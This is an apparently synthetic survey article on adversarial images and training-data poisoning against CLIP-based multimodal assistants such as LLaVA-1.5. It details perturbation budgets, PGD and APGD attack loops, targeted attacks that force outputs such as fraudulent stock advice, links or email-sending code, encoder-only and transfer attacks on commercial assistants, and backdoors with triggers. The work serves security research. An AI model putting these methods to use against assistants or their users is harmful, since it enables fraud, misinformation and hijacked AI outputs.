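# Adversarial images and poisoned training data as threats to CLIP-based multimodal assistants

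## How the assistant turns an image into words, and where an attacker can interfere

A multimodal assistant answers questions about pictures in ordinary language. Most openly published ones join two existing networks. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers (vectors), and a language model uses those vectors and the user's question to produce an answer. For the encoder, developers have often picked CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or a close relative. LLaVA, short for Large Language and Vision Assistant, is probably the best-known assistant of this kind. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University introduced it in 2023, and an improved version from the same year, LLaVA-1.5, has become a standard test subject in research on attacks.

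An attacker can alter the image that the assistant receives, so that a photo of one thing produces an answer about another, or plant examples in the data used to train the encoder or the assistant. How well either attack works depends on how the assistant turns an image into an answer.

### From photograph to answer

Suppose a user uploads a holiday photo to LLaVA-1.5 and asks what is in it. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), the software first pads the photo to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes cropping instead of padding, which would remove the edges of a wide photo before it reaches the model.

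The square image goes to CLIP's image half, a network called ViT-L/14. ViT stands for vision transformer, L for large, and 14 for the side, in pixels, of the square patches the network cuts the image into. The image is 336 pixels on a side, and 336 / 14 = 24, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each holding 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The network outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). Its attention layers mix information among all the patches, so a disturbance in one corner of the image can end up in any of the 576 vectors. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that shifting an image by less than a pixel changes the content of every patch, and that attention then spreads the changes further.

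The language model expects vectors of a different length, the length it uses for words. A small network, the projector, does the conversion. In LLaVA-1.5 it has two layers, and it turns each 1,024-number vector into one of 4,096 numbers in the version with 7 billion parameters, as *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) notes, or 5,120 in the 13-billion version. The program then lines up the 576 projected vectors with the vectors for the words of the question and hands the whole row to Vicuna, a language model derived from Meta's Llama. Vicuna produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. With $v$ for the image, $q$ for the question and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

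$$p(a \mid v, q) = \prod_i p(a_i \mid v, q, a_{<i})$$

where $a_{<i}$ means the tokens so far. So every word of the answer can depend on the image vectors and on the words before it. No intermediate caption exists that a person or a filter could check. The first readable account of the photo is the answer itself.

### What CLIP's training rewards

CLIP also has a text encoder, which LLaVA does not use, but the image encoder got its abilities by training alongside it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from public sources on the internet, using a list of 500,000 search queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. They then trained the two encoders to match images with their accompanying text.

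Take a batch of $N$ image–caption pairs. The image encoder gives image $i$ a vector $u_i$ and the text encoder gives caption $j$ a vector $w_j$, both scaled to length 1, so that their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Multiply that by a learned factor $c$ to get a score $s_{ij} = c\,(u_i \cdot w_j)$. The contrastive loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

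The first term is small when image $i$ scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption $i$ scores higher with its own image than with the other images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so there were over a billion wrong pairings to push apart at every step.

The trained pair can sort images into categories it wasn't trained to recognize. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog". The pair encodes the captions and the image, and the user picks the category whose caption has the highest cosine similarity with the image. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification. With this method, the pair correctly classified 76.2% of images on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

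An attacker can also exploit the rule. Suppose the image has a cosine of 0.28 with the dog caption and 0.22 with a caption about bread (invented figures, but of a plausible size). Radford and colleagues capped the factor $c$ at 100, and at that value the scores are 28 and 22. The difference of 6 gives odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of the dog. An attacker who can shift the image vector slightly, so that the two cosines swap, gets odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of bread.

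The loss doesn't check whether a caption is true, only whether it belongs to its image in the training data, and a poisoner can exploit that. It also has no term that encourages nearly identical images to have nearly identical vectors. The only variation that Radford and colleagues applied to their training images was a random square crop, which doesn't prepare the model for deliberately chosen pixel changes.

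The contrastive loss compares a single summary vector per image, while LLaVA takes the patch vectors. Both come from the same network, so disturbing one tends to disturb the other, but an attack tuned to the summary vector won't necessarily move all 576 patch vectors where the attacker wants them.

### Which parts learn, and when

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the original LLaVA in two stages, keeping the vision encoder frozen in both. In the first, they used 595,000 captioned images and updated only the projector, so that it would produce image vectors the language model could use. In the second, called instruction tuning, they used 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images and updated the projector and the language model together. GPT-4 had written those answers from human captions and lists of objects with their positions, without seeing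 the images.

LLaVA-1.5 follows the same training schedule with a better projector and more varied data. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that training takes about a day on eight A100 processors.

| Training step | Examples | Vision encoder | Projector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own training | 400 million image–caption pairs | learns | absent | absent |
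| LLaVA-1.5, stage 1 | 558,000 image–caption pairs | frozen | learns | frozen |
| LLaVA-1.5, stage 2 | 665,000 instruction examples | frozen | learns | learns |

Because the encoder is frozen, bad examples in the instruction data can change how the assistant talks about the encoder's output, but they cannot change the encoder itself. Freezing also helps an attacker, because the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5 has exactly the same weights as the one OpenAI released publicly. An attacker can download that encoder, design an image against it, and know that the assistant's first stage will respond identically. A flaw in a public encoder also passes to every assistant built on it.

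Most open models still use a separate image encoder, though often not CLIP's. LLaVA-NeXT uses the same encoder as its predecessor, LLaVA-1.5, while LLaVA-Video uses SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, according to *Script* (2025). InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL have their own encoders. Qwen2.5-VL's has no matching text encoder, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), so an attacker cannot directly adjust an image to match a caption, as they can with CLIP. The companies behind the GPT, Claude and Gemini assistants do not publish their encoders. To attack those assistants, an attacker has to make the image on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that the effect transfers to the target.

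### Adversarial images and the perturbation budget

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered to make a model misread it or do what the attacker wants. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an elephant photo that a network labels correctly at first, but confidently labels as a clock after faint changes.

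"Faint" needs a number, or the attacker could just paste in a photo of a clock. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). If $x$ is the original image and $z$ the altered one, the rule is

$$\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

which says that the largest change to any single colour value may not exceed ε. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as fractions such as 4/255. Some drop the denominator and write ε = 4 for the same thing.

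An image for LLaVA-1.5 has 336 × 336 pixels with three colour values each, or 338,688 values. At a limit of 4/255, the attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 4 levels, about 1.6% of the full range. Each value then has nine possible settings (fewer if it is already near black or full brightness), so there are up to 9 to the power of 338,688 permitted images, a number with roughly 323,000 digits. Each change has only a small effect on the output, but the attacker can choose all the changes together so that their effects add up. LLaVA-NeXT, at 672 × 672 pixels, has four times as many values to adjust.

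Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that adding image input makes a language model much easier to attack because colour values vary almost continuously. An attacker can nearly always find a small change that makes the image slightly more effective, whereas text can change only in jumps from one token to another.

In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so the attacker looks for the change within the budget that makes the correct answer least probable under $p(a \mid v, q)$. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an answer in advance, perhaps a sentence containing a fraudulent link, and looks for the change within the budget that makes that answer most probable. Targeted attacks are harder and usually more useful to a criminal.

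### How visible the changes are

Tests on people give mixed results on whether these changes are visible, though research papers tend to call them imperceptible. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses the word for attacks at 4/255.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey in which 330 people each judged 50 bird pictures after seeing examples of clean and altered ones. They recognised altered images more than half the time at 4/255 and above, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. When Zhao and colleagues tested their own attack on other photos, participants caught only 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255, even though they knew that some images were altered. Part of the gap is probably because the bird survey contained five versions of each photo, one clean and four altered,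 which people could compare.

The attack method also affects how visible the changes are. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images, all altered within 16/255 by one of four methods, and asked for the 20 that looked most altered. People picked 84% of the AnyAttack images and about 30% of those from M-Attack and its successor. Since everyone had to pick exactly half, these figures rank the methods but don't measure how visible each one's changes are. The ranking makes sense because the budget is only a maximum, and at 16/255 AnyAttack changed the average colour value by about 14 levels, while M-Attack changed it by about 8.

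People notice more of the changes when they can see the original image alongside the attacked one. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared such pairs and rated the difference from 1 (not visible) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average rating stayed under 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-made pictures, reports a computed measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. The average score was 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255, and *RAID* declines to call either budget imperceptible.

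These tests suggest that a change of 4/255 goes unnoticed by nearly anyone who isn't looking for it, 8/255 is borderline, and 16/255 often shows as odd grain or texture. Ordinary users are less likely to recognize tampering than the people tested, because nobody has warned them and they have no original for comparison. Even if they notice the change, they may well attribute it to a harmless imaging fault, as Veerabadran and colleagues note.

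### Who can get in, and where

An attacker can interfere most easily through the image the assistant is given at the time of use. The attacker may be a user who wants the assistant to drop its refusals, or a stranger whose image the assistant processes from a web page, shop listing or email. Schlarmann and colleagues worry most about the stranger, who could spread altered images online to defraud or misinform people on a large scale. This attacker doesn't need access to training data.

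The attacker does need some knowledge of the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each colour value affects the output. This is realistic for LLaVA, since anyone can download it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks weights and gradients and must rely on surrogates or repeated queries, which is the normal situation with a commercial assistant. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, sorted 65 studies this way and counted 36 black-box, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 mixed. Not everyone uses the labels the same way. Malik and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the weights and gradients and is ignorant only of the random changes that the user makes to each image before the model gets it.

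The remaining points of entry all involve training. Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change how the finished model behaves. Often the aim is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, train their backdoored models to produce the sentence "you have been hacked lol". On images without the trigger, a backdoored assistant describes what is there and seems fine. Poisoning gets less attention than the rest of the field, with Jain and colleagues placing 11 of their 65 studies in this category.

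To poison an encoder, an attacker has to get images and captions onto web pages that somebody will later scrape. That takes a website, or the ability to post on one, and some luck with timing. OpenAI had finished collecting CLIP's training data by early 2021, so an attacker who starts now can't poison the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, but could poison encoders trained later. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) lists LAION, COYO and DataComp among the large web datasets that developers have used to train open copies of CLIP. It also notes that OpenAI's own CLIP filtered the two billion pairs of LAION-2B. Such a filter would probably reject a cat photo paired with a caption about lorries, so attackers have an incentive to be subtler. The section on poisoning CLIP's data covers how many pairs an attacker needs.

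The instruction-tuning data is far smaller, so each planted example has more influence. Liu and colleagues assembled the 665,000 examples for LLaVA-1.5 entirely from public sources: 158,000 came from the original LLaVA set, 86,000 from Visual Genome, 83,000 from VQAv2, and the rest from seven others. To tamper with the official copies of these well-known research collections, an attacker would have to break into wherever they are stored. More plausibly, an attacker would contribute to a newer, less closely watched dataset, upload a doctored copy of an old one, or work for a contractor that writes examples for a company's private fine-tuning.

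An attacker can also release a finished model that is already poisoned. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker takes an open assistant, trains the projector (and perhaps some small add-on weights in the language model) on poisoned examples, and puts the result online for others to download. This attacker has the easiest job of all the training-time attackers, because nobody else curates the data, the attacker can poison as large a share of it as necessary, and training takes little computing power because the projector is small. The hard part is persuading people to download a stranger's model, though developers who want a version for a specialised task do so fairly often.

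### How researchers keep score

CIDEr, one of three measures that recur in this research, scores a generated caption by the short word sequences it shares with human-written captions of the same image, giving rarer sequences more weight. Higher is better, and the score is not a percentage. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues on COCO, a collection of everyday photos, LLaVA-1.5's score falls from 115.5 to 3.1 when the images are attacked at 4/255. A score of 3 means that the caption has almost nothing in common with what people wrote.

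Question-answering accuracy is the percentage of questions about images that the assistant answers correctly. On VQAv2, a standard set of such questions, the same attack lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 74.5% to 0.0%.

An attacker who uses an untargeted adversarial image wants a low CIDEr score or low accuracy, but one who plants a backdoor wants high scores on clean images, because a visibly worse model would attract suspicion. Papers on backdoors therefore report these clean-image scores alongside the attack success rate.

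The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and researchers define success separately for each study. Success is easy to judge for a backdoor meant to produce a fixed sentence, since the sentence either appears or doesn't. For a targeted image attack on a commercial assistant, someone has to judge whether the assistant's description is close enough to the attacker's chosen picture. Zhao and colleagues scored one set of images against GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in four ways. The success rate was 68%, while three increasingly strict keyword tests gave 79%, 56% and 21%. Their success rate for the same attack, model and budget also varied between experiments, from 60% in the main comparison to 53% on a larger set of 1,000 image pairs. A ten-point difference between two papers may therefore mean very little, and comparing results from papers with different criteria can be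 meaningless.

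## Altering an image when the model's weights are known

In a white-box attack on LLaVA-1.5, the attacker computes gradients by backpropagation, as developers do when they train a neural network. The attacker then uses the gradients to adjust the image instead of the model's weights.

### Why tiny changes add up

Imagine a much simpler model, which multiplies each colour value $x_i$ (on a scale from 0 to 1) by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

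$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{338{,}688} w_i x_i$$

Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Moving one colour value by 4/255 changes the score by about 0.000016, which is nothing. But the attacker can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way:

$$338{,}688 \times 0.001 \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 5.3$$

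If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds between two answers, a shift of 5.3 multiplies those odds by about 200. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the score by $\sqrt{338{,}688} \times 0.001 \times 4/255$, or about 0.009. This is why ordinary camera noise rarely confuses a model, while a carefully chosen pattern that is equally faint can.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2015, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025). In the best-known example, an image classifier labelled a photo "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a single change to all the pixels, of at most 0.007 per pixel (just under 2/255), it labelled the photo "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

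### Projected gradient descent

A real network isn't linear, so the gradient is only accurate close to the current image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. If $x$ is the original image, $x_t$ the image after $t$ steps, $L$ the loss that the attacker wants to raise and $\alpha$ the step size, then

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t))\big)$$

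In each step, the attacker's program does four things:

1. It runs the current image through the model and computes the loss.
2. It works backwards to the gradient, which has one number for each colour value.
3. It keeps only the sign of each number and moves the colour value by $\alpha$ in that direction. Values with a small gradient therefore move as far as those with a large one, as in the toy example.
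4. It clips the result, an operation written $\Pi_\varepsilon$, so that no value is more than $\varepsilon$ from where it started or outside the range of valid colours.

If a colour value starts at 120 and the budget is 4/255, the value has to stay between 116 and 124. With steps of 1/255, six positive gradients in a row raise it to 124 in four steps, and it stays there for the last two. If changes elsewhere in the image later make a lower value more useful, the gradient's sign flips and the value comes back down. To lower a loss instead of raising it, the attacker subtracts the step.

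The attacker has to pick a step size, and a bad choice can make the attack look weaker than it should. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD), from 2020, adjusts the step size automatically. It begins with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves them and resumes from the best image so far. Most of the tests below use APGD.

### Disturbing the encoder or steering the answer

The attacker still has to choose the loss $L$. One option is to ignore the language model and disturb only what the encoder produces. If $f(z)$ stands for the patch vectors that the encoder gives for an image $z$, the attacker raises

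$$L_{\text{enc}}(z) = -\cos\big(f(z), f(x)\big)$$

which pushes the embedding of the altered image away from that of the original. At the start the two images are identical, the cosine is at its maximum and the gradient is zero, so the attacker has to add a little random noise before the first step.

The other option is to attack the assistant end to end, using the probability of a whole answer from the previous section:

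$$L_{\text{ans}}(z) = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid z, q, a_{<i})$$

For an untargeted attack, $a$ is the correct answer and the attacker raises this loss. For a targeted attack, $a$ is a sentence the attacker chooses, and the attacker lowers the loss. Malik and colleagues point out that developers train the assistant with this same loss, so an attacker can reuse the training code almost unchanged.

The encoder loss doesn't involve the question, the answer or the language model, so an attacker can compute it without knowing what the user will ask, and it works the same way on every assistant built on that encoder. It also takes much less compute, because the program only backpropagates through the encoder, which is usually a small part of the assistant. In the four newer assistants that Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, the encoder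 holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters.

An attacker who uses only the encoder can't target a particular sentence. The nearest equivalent is to choose a second image and alter the first so that its embedding moves closer to the second's, in the hope that the assistant will describe the second image instead. An attacker who wants the assistant to output an exact link has to optimize the image using the language model as well.

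### Making the assistant output a chosen sentence

Schlarmann and Hein introduced stealthy targeted attacks of this kind in 2023, in which the user must not notice anything odd about the image. They tested OpenFlamingo, an open assistant with the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model. According to Fox and colleagues, Schlarmann and Hein found that changes as small as 1/255 were enough to control OpenFlamingo's captions completely.

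In the follow-up, Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B output six target texts, using 25 images for each. One text told the user to sell their stocks because markets were crashing, one was a bare web link, and one was a line of code that would send an email if the assistant were connected to a mail program. They counted an attempt as successful only if the output contained the exact text. With 10,000 steps of APGD, all 150 attempts succeeded at 4/255, as did all 150 at 2/255.

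The number of steps matters a great deal at the smaller budget of 2/255, where the success rate dropped to 59.3% with 500 steps. The insult "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore" still worked on all 25 images, but the email code worked on only 7, perhaps because it looks unlike a caption. Stopping at 500 steps would therefore give the false impression that LLaVA has some resistance to very faint changes. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough every time.

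Malik and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with their own trained copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 25 images, three target captions and 10,000 steps. Success rates were again close to 100% at both 4/255 and 8/255, so the result holds across more than one laboratory's code and set of weights. It still depends on the attacker knowing the request, which in these tests is to caption the image. The studies don't establish how often the assistant would still produce the chosen sentence if asked an unexpected question.

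### Why one run of an attack isn't enough

Untargeted attacks are just as damaging. In Schlarmann and colleagues' results from the previous section, attacks at 4/255 reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's CIDEr score on COCO captions to 3.1 and its accuracy on VQAv2 to zero. Halving the budget to 2/255 only raises these scores to 4.0 and 2.9%. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images, accuracy falls from 37.1% to 0.5% at 2/255 and to zero at 4/255.

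Other studies report higher scores for the same model at the same budget. Malik and colleagues got a CIDEr of 12.9 on COCO and 28.4% on VQAv2 with a single run of APGD at 4/255. The scores differ mostly because the researchers put different amounts of effort into their attacks. A score under attack is only an upper limit on how the model would do against the worst image within the budget, because the attack may have missed more harmful images. When two attacks have the same budget, the lower score is therefore closer to the model's worst-case performance.

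A single run of the attack can fail because it pushes the model away from only one human caption. COCO has five for each image, and CIDEr compares the model's caption with all five, so the model may still produce a caption that resembles one of the other four. Researchers also tend to run the attack at half precision (16-bit numbers) to save time, and the rounding can erase small but useful differences in the gradient.

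The APGD ensemble that Schlarmann and colleagues devised goes through several stages. For captions, it works like this:

1. Run APGD for 100 steps at half precision against the first human caption.
2. Score the results, and set aside every image whose CIDEr is already below 10.
3. Repeat with the next human caption on the images that are left, until all five have had a turn.
4. Take the images that still score too high and attack them again at single precision (32-bit numbers), starting from the altered version that did the most damage so far.

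For questions, the ensemble uses the five most common of the ten human answers. It then adds targeted attacks that try to make the assistant answer "Maybe" or "Word". These help because an attack that makes "two" less likely might leave the assistant answering "2", which is still correct, whereas "Word" is wrong for nearly every question.

Dropping the easy images early also saves time. On 200 images, the ensemble took 40 minutes against OpenFlamingo. Schlarmann and Hein's earlier method, which runs one attack at single precision, took just over five hours and was less effective.

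The gap between a single run and the ensemble is largest, and matters most, on models that are meant to be robust. When Schlarmann and colleagues gave OpenFlamingo a CLIP encoder retrained to resist attacks (a defence covered in a later section), the model scored 55.6 on COCO under the older attack at 4/255, but only 21.7 under the ensemble. With the ordinary encoder, the scores were 2.9 and 1.1, a difference too small to change anyone's conclusion.

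Malik and colleagues' results contain another hint that a single run can miss stronger attacks. On TextVQA, LLaVA scored 6.2% at 4/255 and 6.5% at 8/255. A perfect attack could never give a higher score at the larger budget, because every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The 0.3-point difference could come from a couple of questions out of 500, but the ensemble reduced accuracy at 8/255 to zero. It did the same on VQAv2, where a single run had left accuracy at 26.3%.

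### Attacking the encoder alone

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage an attacker can do using only the encoder loss. They ran PGD for 100 steps of 1/255 against CLIP's image encoder, then gave the altered images to several assistants. They call this a grey-box attack because the attacker needs only the encoder's weights, though Zini and colleagues call nearly the same setup white-box.

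The table compares VEAttack with the two end-to-end attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255. The times are for attacking and scoring the whole COCO test set on one processor. They come from Mei and colleagues, who estimated the times for the end-to-end attacks from a smaller sample.

| Attack | Weights needed | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 accuracy | TextVQA accuracy | Hours for COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
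| None | none | 115.5 | 74.5% | 37.1% | 1.3 |
| Single APGD run | whole assistant | 13.1 | 25.3% | 8.1% | 25.5 |
| APGD ensemble | whole assistant | 3.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.9 |
| VEAttack | encoder only | 7.1 | 38.4% | 10.1% | 8.5 |

VEAttack beats a single end-to-end run on captions and takes a third of the time. It does worse on questions, especially those in VQAv2, and the ensemble is stronger on everything. Mei and colleagues report an eightfold saving over the ensemble, but they used a version of VEAttack with half as many steps and twice the budget. At equal budgets the saving is still large, at about fivefold.

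Two choices account for much of VEAttack's strength. The first is to attack the patch vectors that LLaVA uses. Some earlier attacks targeted CLIP's single summary vector, and when Mei and colleagues did the same, LLaVA kept a COCO score of 25.5 instead of falling to 7.1. To explain this, they derive a limit on how much of a change aimed at the summary vector carries over to the patch vectors. With $n$ patches, the ratio is at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$, or one eighth for LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches. The proof assumes a single attention layer that gives all patches nearly equal weight, so the one eighth is a rough guide, and the measured scores are better evidence.

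The second choice is to compare the vectors by their cosine. When Mei and colleagues used squared distance instead, the COCO score was 39.6. They suggest that squared distance lets the attack concentrate its changes in a few dimensions, which the projector may largely ignore.

Mei and colleagues also prove that the disturbance must reach the language model if the projector is a single matrix $W$, as in the original LLaVA. A change of size $\Delta$ in the patch vectors then changes the language model's input by at least $\sigma_{\min}\Delta$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $W$. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to LLaVA-1.5, whose projector has two layers, and a changed input doesn't always change the answer. The experiments are more persuasive. Adding the language model's internal states to VEAttack's objective made almost no difference on COCO (7.3 instead of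 7.1) and took nearly four times as long.

Schlarmann and colleagues found something similar from the other direction. They took images made end to end against OpenFlamingo and gave them to LLaVA, whose COCO score fell to 25.5. Images made against LLaVA brought OpenFlamingo down from 79.7 to 8.3. The two assistants have different language models and different ways of connecting them to the encoder, so most of the damage must come through the encoder they share. (The next section covers whether such images also work on commercial assistants.)

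Encoder-only attacks work on newer assistants too. Zini and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision, using 1,000 ImageNet photos and 50 steps. A separate language model judged whether the assistant's description still matched the original photo. At a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the untargeted attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four. People can often see changes of that size. The budget is also more than three times the one in the table, so the result doesn't show that these models are as fragile as LLaVA at 4/255.

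Zini and colleagues had far less success in making an assistant describe a second, randomly chosen photo. At the same budget, the success rate was 41% for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision may be highly robust, as they conclude, but its rate didn't improve even when they quadrupled the budget, which could also mean that the attack was getting stuck. They used squared distance and only 50 steps, both of which weakened attacks on LLaVA in the other studies.

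Attacking the encoder alone took 13–16% of the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100 processor, or roughly 10 to 13 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer has. Attacking the full model took 44–47%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds per image, while the attack on the full model ran for over 20 minutes without success.

### LLaVA compared with Llama 3.2 Vision

Some model designs may resist these attacks better than others. Fox and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta's first open model that accepts images, by attacking both with untargeted PGD on 500 questions from VQAv2. Llama 3.2 Vision has a larger image encoder and feeds the image into the language model through extra attention layers, whereas LLaVA puts image vectors in the same input sequence as the words.

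| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 32.4% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision is relatively more robust than LLaVA, because at the largest budget it loses only about 10 points of accuracy and LLaVA loses 36. At a budget of 4/255, however, Llama loses more than LLaVA, falling 10.4 points (24% of its accuracy) compared with 6.8 points (8%).

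Neither conclusion is reliable, because the attack was too weak. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photo with any other picture, yet LLaVA still got half the questions right. Mei and colleagues attacked the same 13-billion-parameter model at 4/255, without using its language model, and its VQAv2 accuracy fell from 75.6% to 37.6%. Fox and colleagues used 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest, far fewer than the 100 or more that other studies usually use.

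The scoring was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if it contained any of the human answers or was contained in one, so "no" would match "snow" if the rule were applied literally. Llama scored 42.8% on unaltered images, far below the 75.2% that Meta reports. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to details of their set-up, such as the prompt format. The test shows that both models lose accuracy even under a weak attack, but it can't establish which is more robust.

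### Whether a specific question helps

At the CVPR conference in 2024, Cui and colleagues argued that an assistant that describes an attacked photo wrongly may still answer a specific question about it correctly, because the question supplies context that the attacker hasn't altered.

VEAttack's images leave LLaVA-1.5-7B with 6% of its normal caption score but 52% of its normal accuracy on VQAv2. Mei and colleagues also found that the language model's attention gives slightly less weight to the image when answering a question than when writing a caption (0.08 against 0.10), and more to the user's words (0.47 against 0.35).

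However, captions and questions are hard to compare. A model that recognises nothing in an image can still guess the answers to many yes-or-no questions, but it can almost never guess a caption. The POPE test gives a better idea of what the assistant can still recognise. It asks very specific questions about whether a particular object is in the image, and the correct answer is "yes" half the time. Its F1 score combines how many of the objects present the assistant finds with how often its "yes" is right, and random guessing would score about 50. VEAttack lowered LLaVA's score from 84.5 to 42.8. A score that low could result from answering "no" too often, but even then the specific questions didn't help LLaVA find the objects.

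In another experiment, Mei and colleagues made images with a single run of APGD for one task and used them on a different task. This separates the effect of the kind of question from the effect of the attacker knowing the question.

| Task the attacker prepared for | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 accuracy | OK-VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5% | 58.9% |
| COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9% | 25.7% |
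| VQAv2 questions | 58.5 | 25.3% | 41.7% |
| OK-VQA questions | 43.8 | 53.3% | 14.6% |

Images made to spoil captions do less harm when the user asks a question instead, as Cui and colleagues would predict. But images made for questions also do less harm when the user asks for a caption, which is a very unspecific request. Switching between the two sets of questions also reduces the harm. A new request seems to protect the assistant mainly because it differs from the one the attacker prepared for, rather than because it is specific.

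If the attacker knows the question, the protection disappears. The APGD ensemble optimises each image for the question that goes with it, and LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 falls to zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported in 2024 that rewording the prompt, either by warning the model about possible tampering or by putting random text before the request, improved the model's results under attack. But when Malik and colleagues tried the same changes on captions against the ensemble at 8/255, they found only marginal gains for LLaVA with its ordinary encoder.

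The claim therefore holds mainly for attackers who have to guess what the user will ask, which includes most strangers who post an altered image on a web page. To get around this, they can attack the encoder alone, as VEAttack does, or optimise one image against many possible prompts. CroPA (Luo et al., 2024) does the latter by adjusting the prompts during the attack so that the image keeps working when the wording changes. However, Mei and colleagues note that this again requires computing gradients through the whole language model.

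## Images made on open encoders that deceive commercial assistants

An attacker can't compute gradients through GPT, Claude or Gemini, so they have to make the image on open vision encoders and hope it also deceives the commercial assistant. Such attacks from before 2025 almost never work on the commercial models of 2026. The best attacks from autumn 2026 work on most of the images researchers have tried, but they need larger pixel changes than white-box attacks do, and researchers use lenient criteria for success.

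### The shared objective

These attacks are targeted, but the target is a picture rather than a sentence. The attacker starts with a photo $x$, perhaps of a butterfly, and picks a second picture $t$, perhaps of a man asleep in a bed full of cats. The assistant should describe the man and the cats when someone uploads the butterfly. With $M$ open encoders $f_1, \dots, f_M$, the attacker looks for the image $z$ that minimises

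$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\Big[1-\cos\big(f_m(A(z)),\, f_m(B(t))\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight of encoder $m$, and $A$ and $B$ each take a new random crop of a picture at every step and enlarge it to full size. The bracket is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The search uses PGD or a close variant.

Attacks use several encoders because an attack on only one will exploit quirks that no other model shares. The usual set is three CLIP image encoders: two from OpenAI, with patches of 16 and 32 pixels, and a larger one trained on LAION-2B, with patches of 14 pixels. The random crops also make the attack less dependent on the quirks of each encoder. They put a given pixel in a different patch at every step, so a pattern that works only when aligned with one particular grid doesn't survive.

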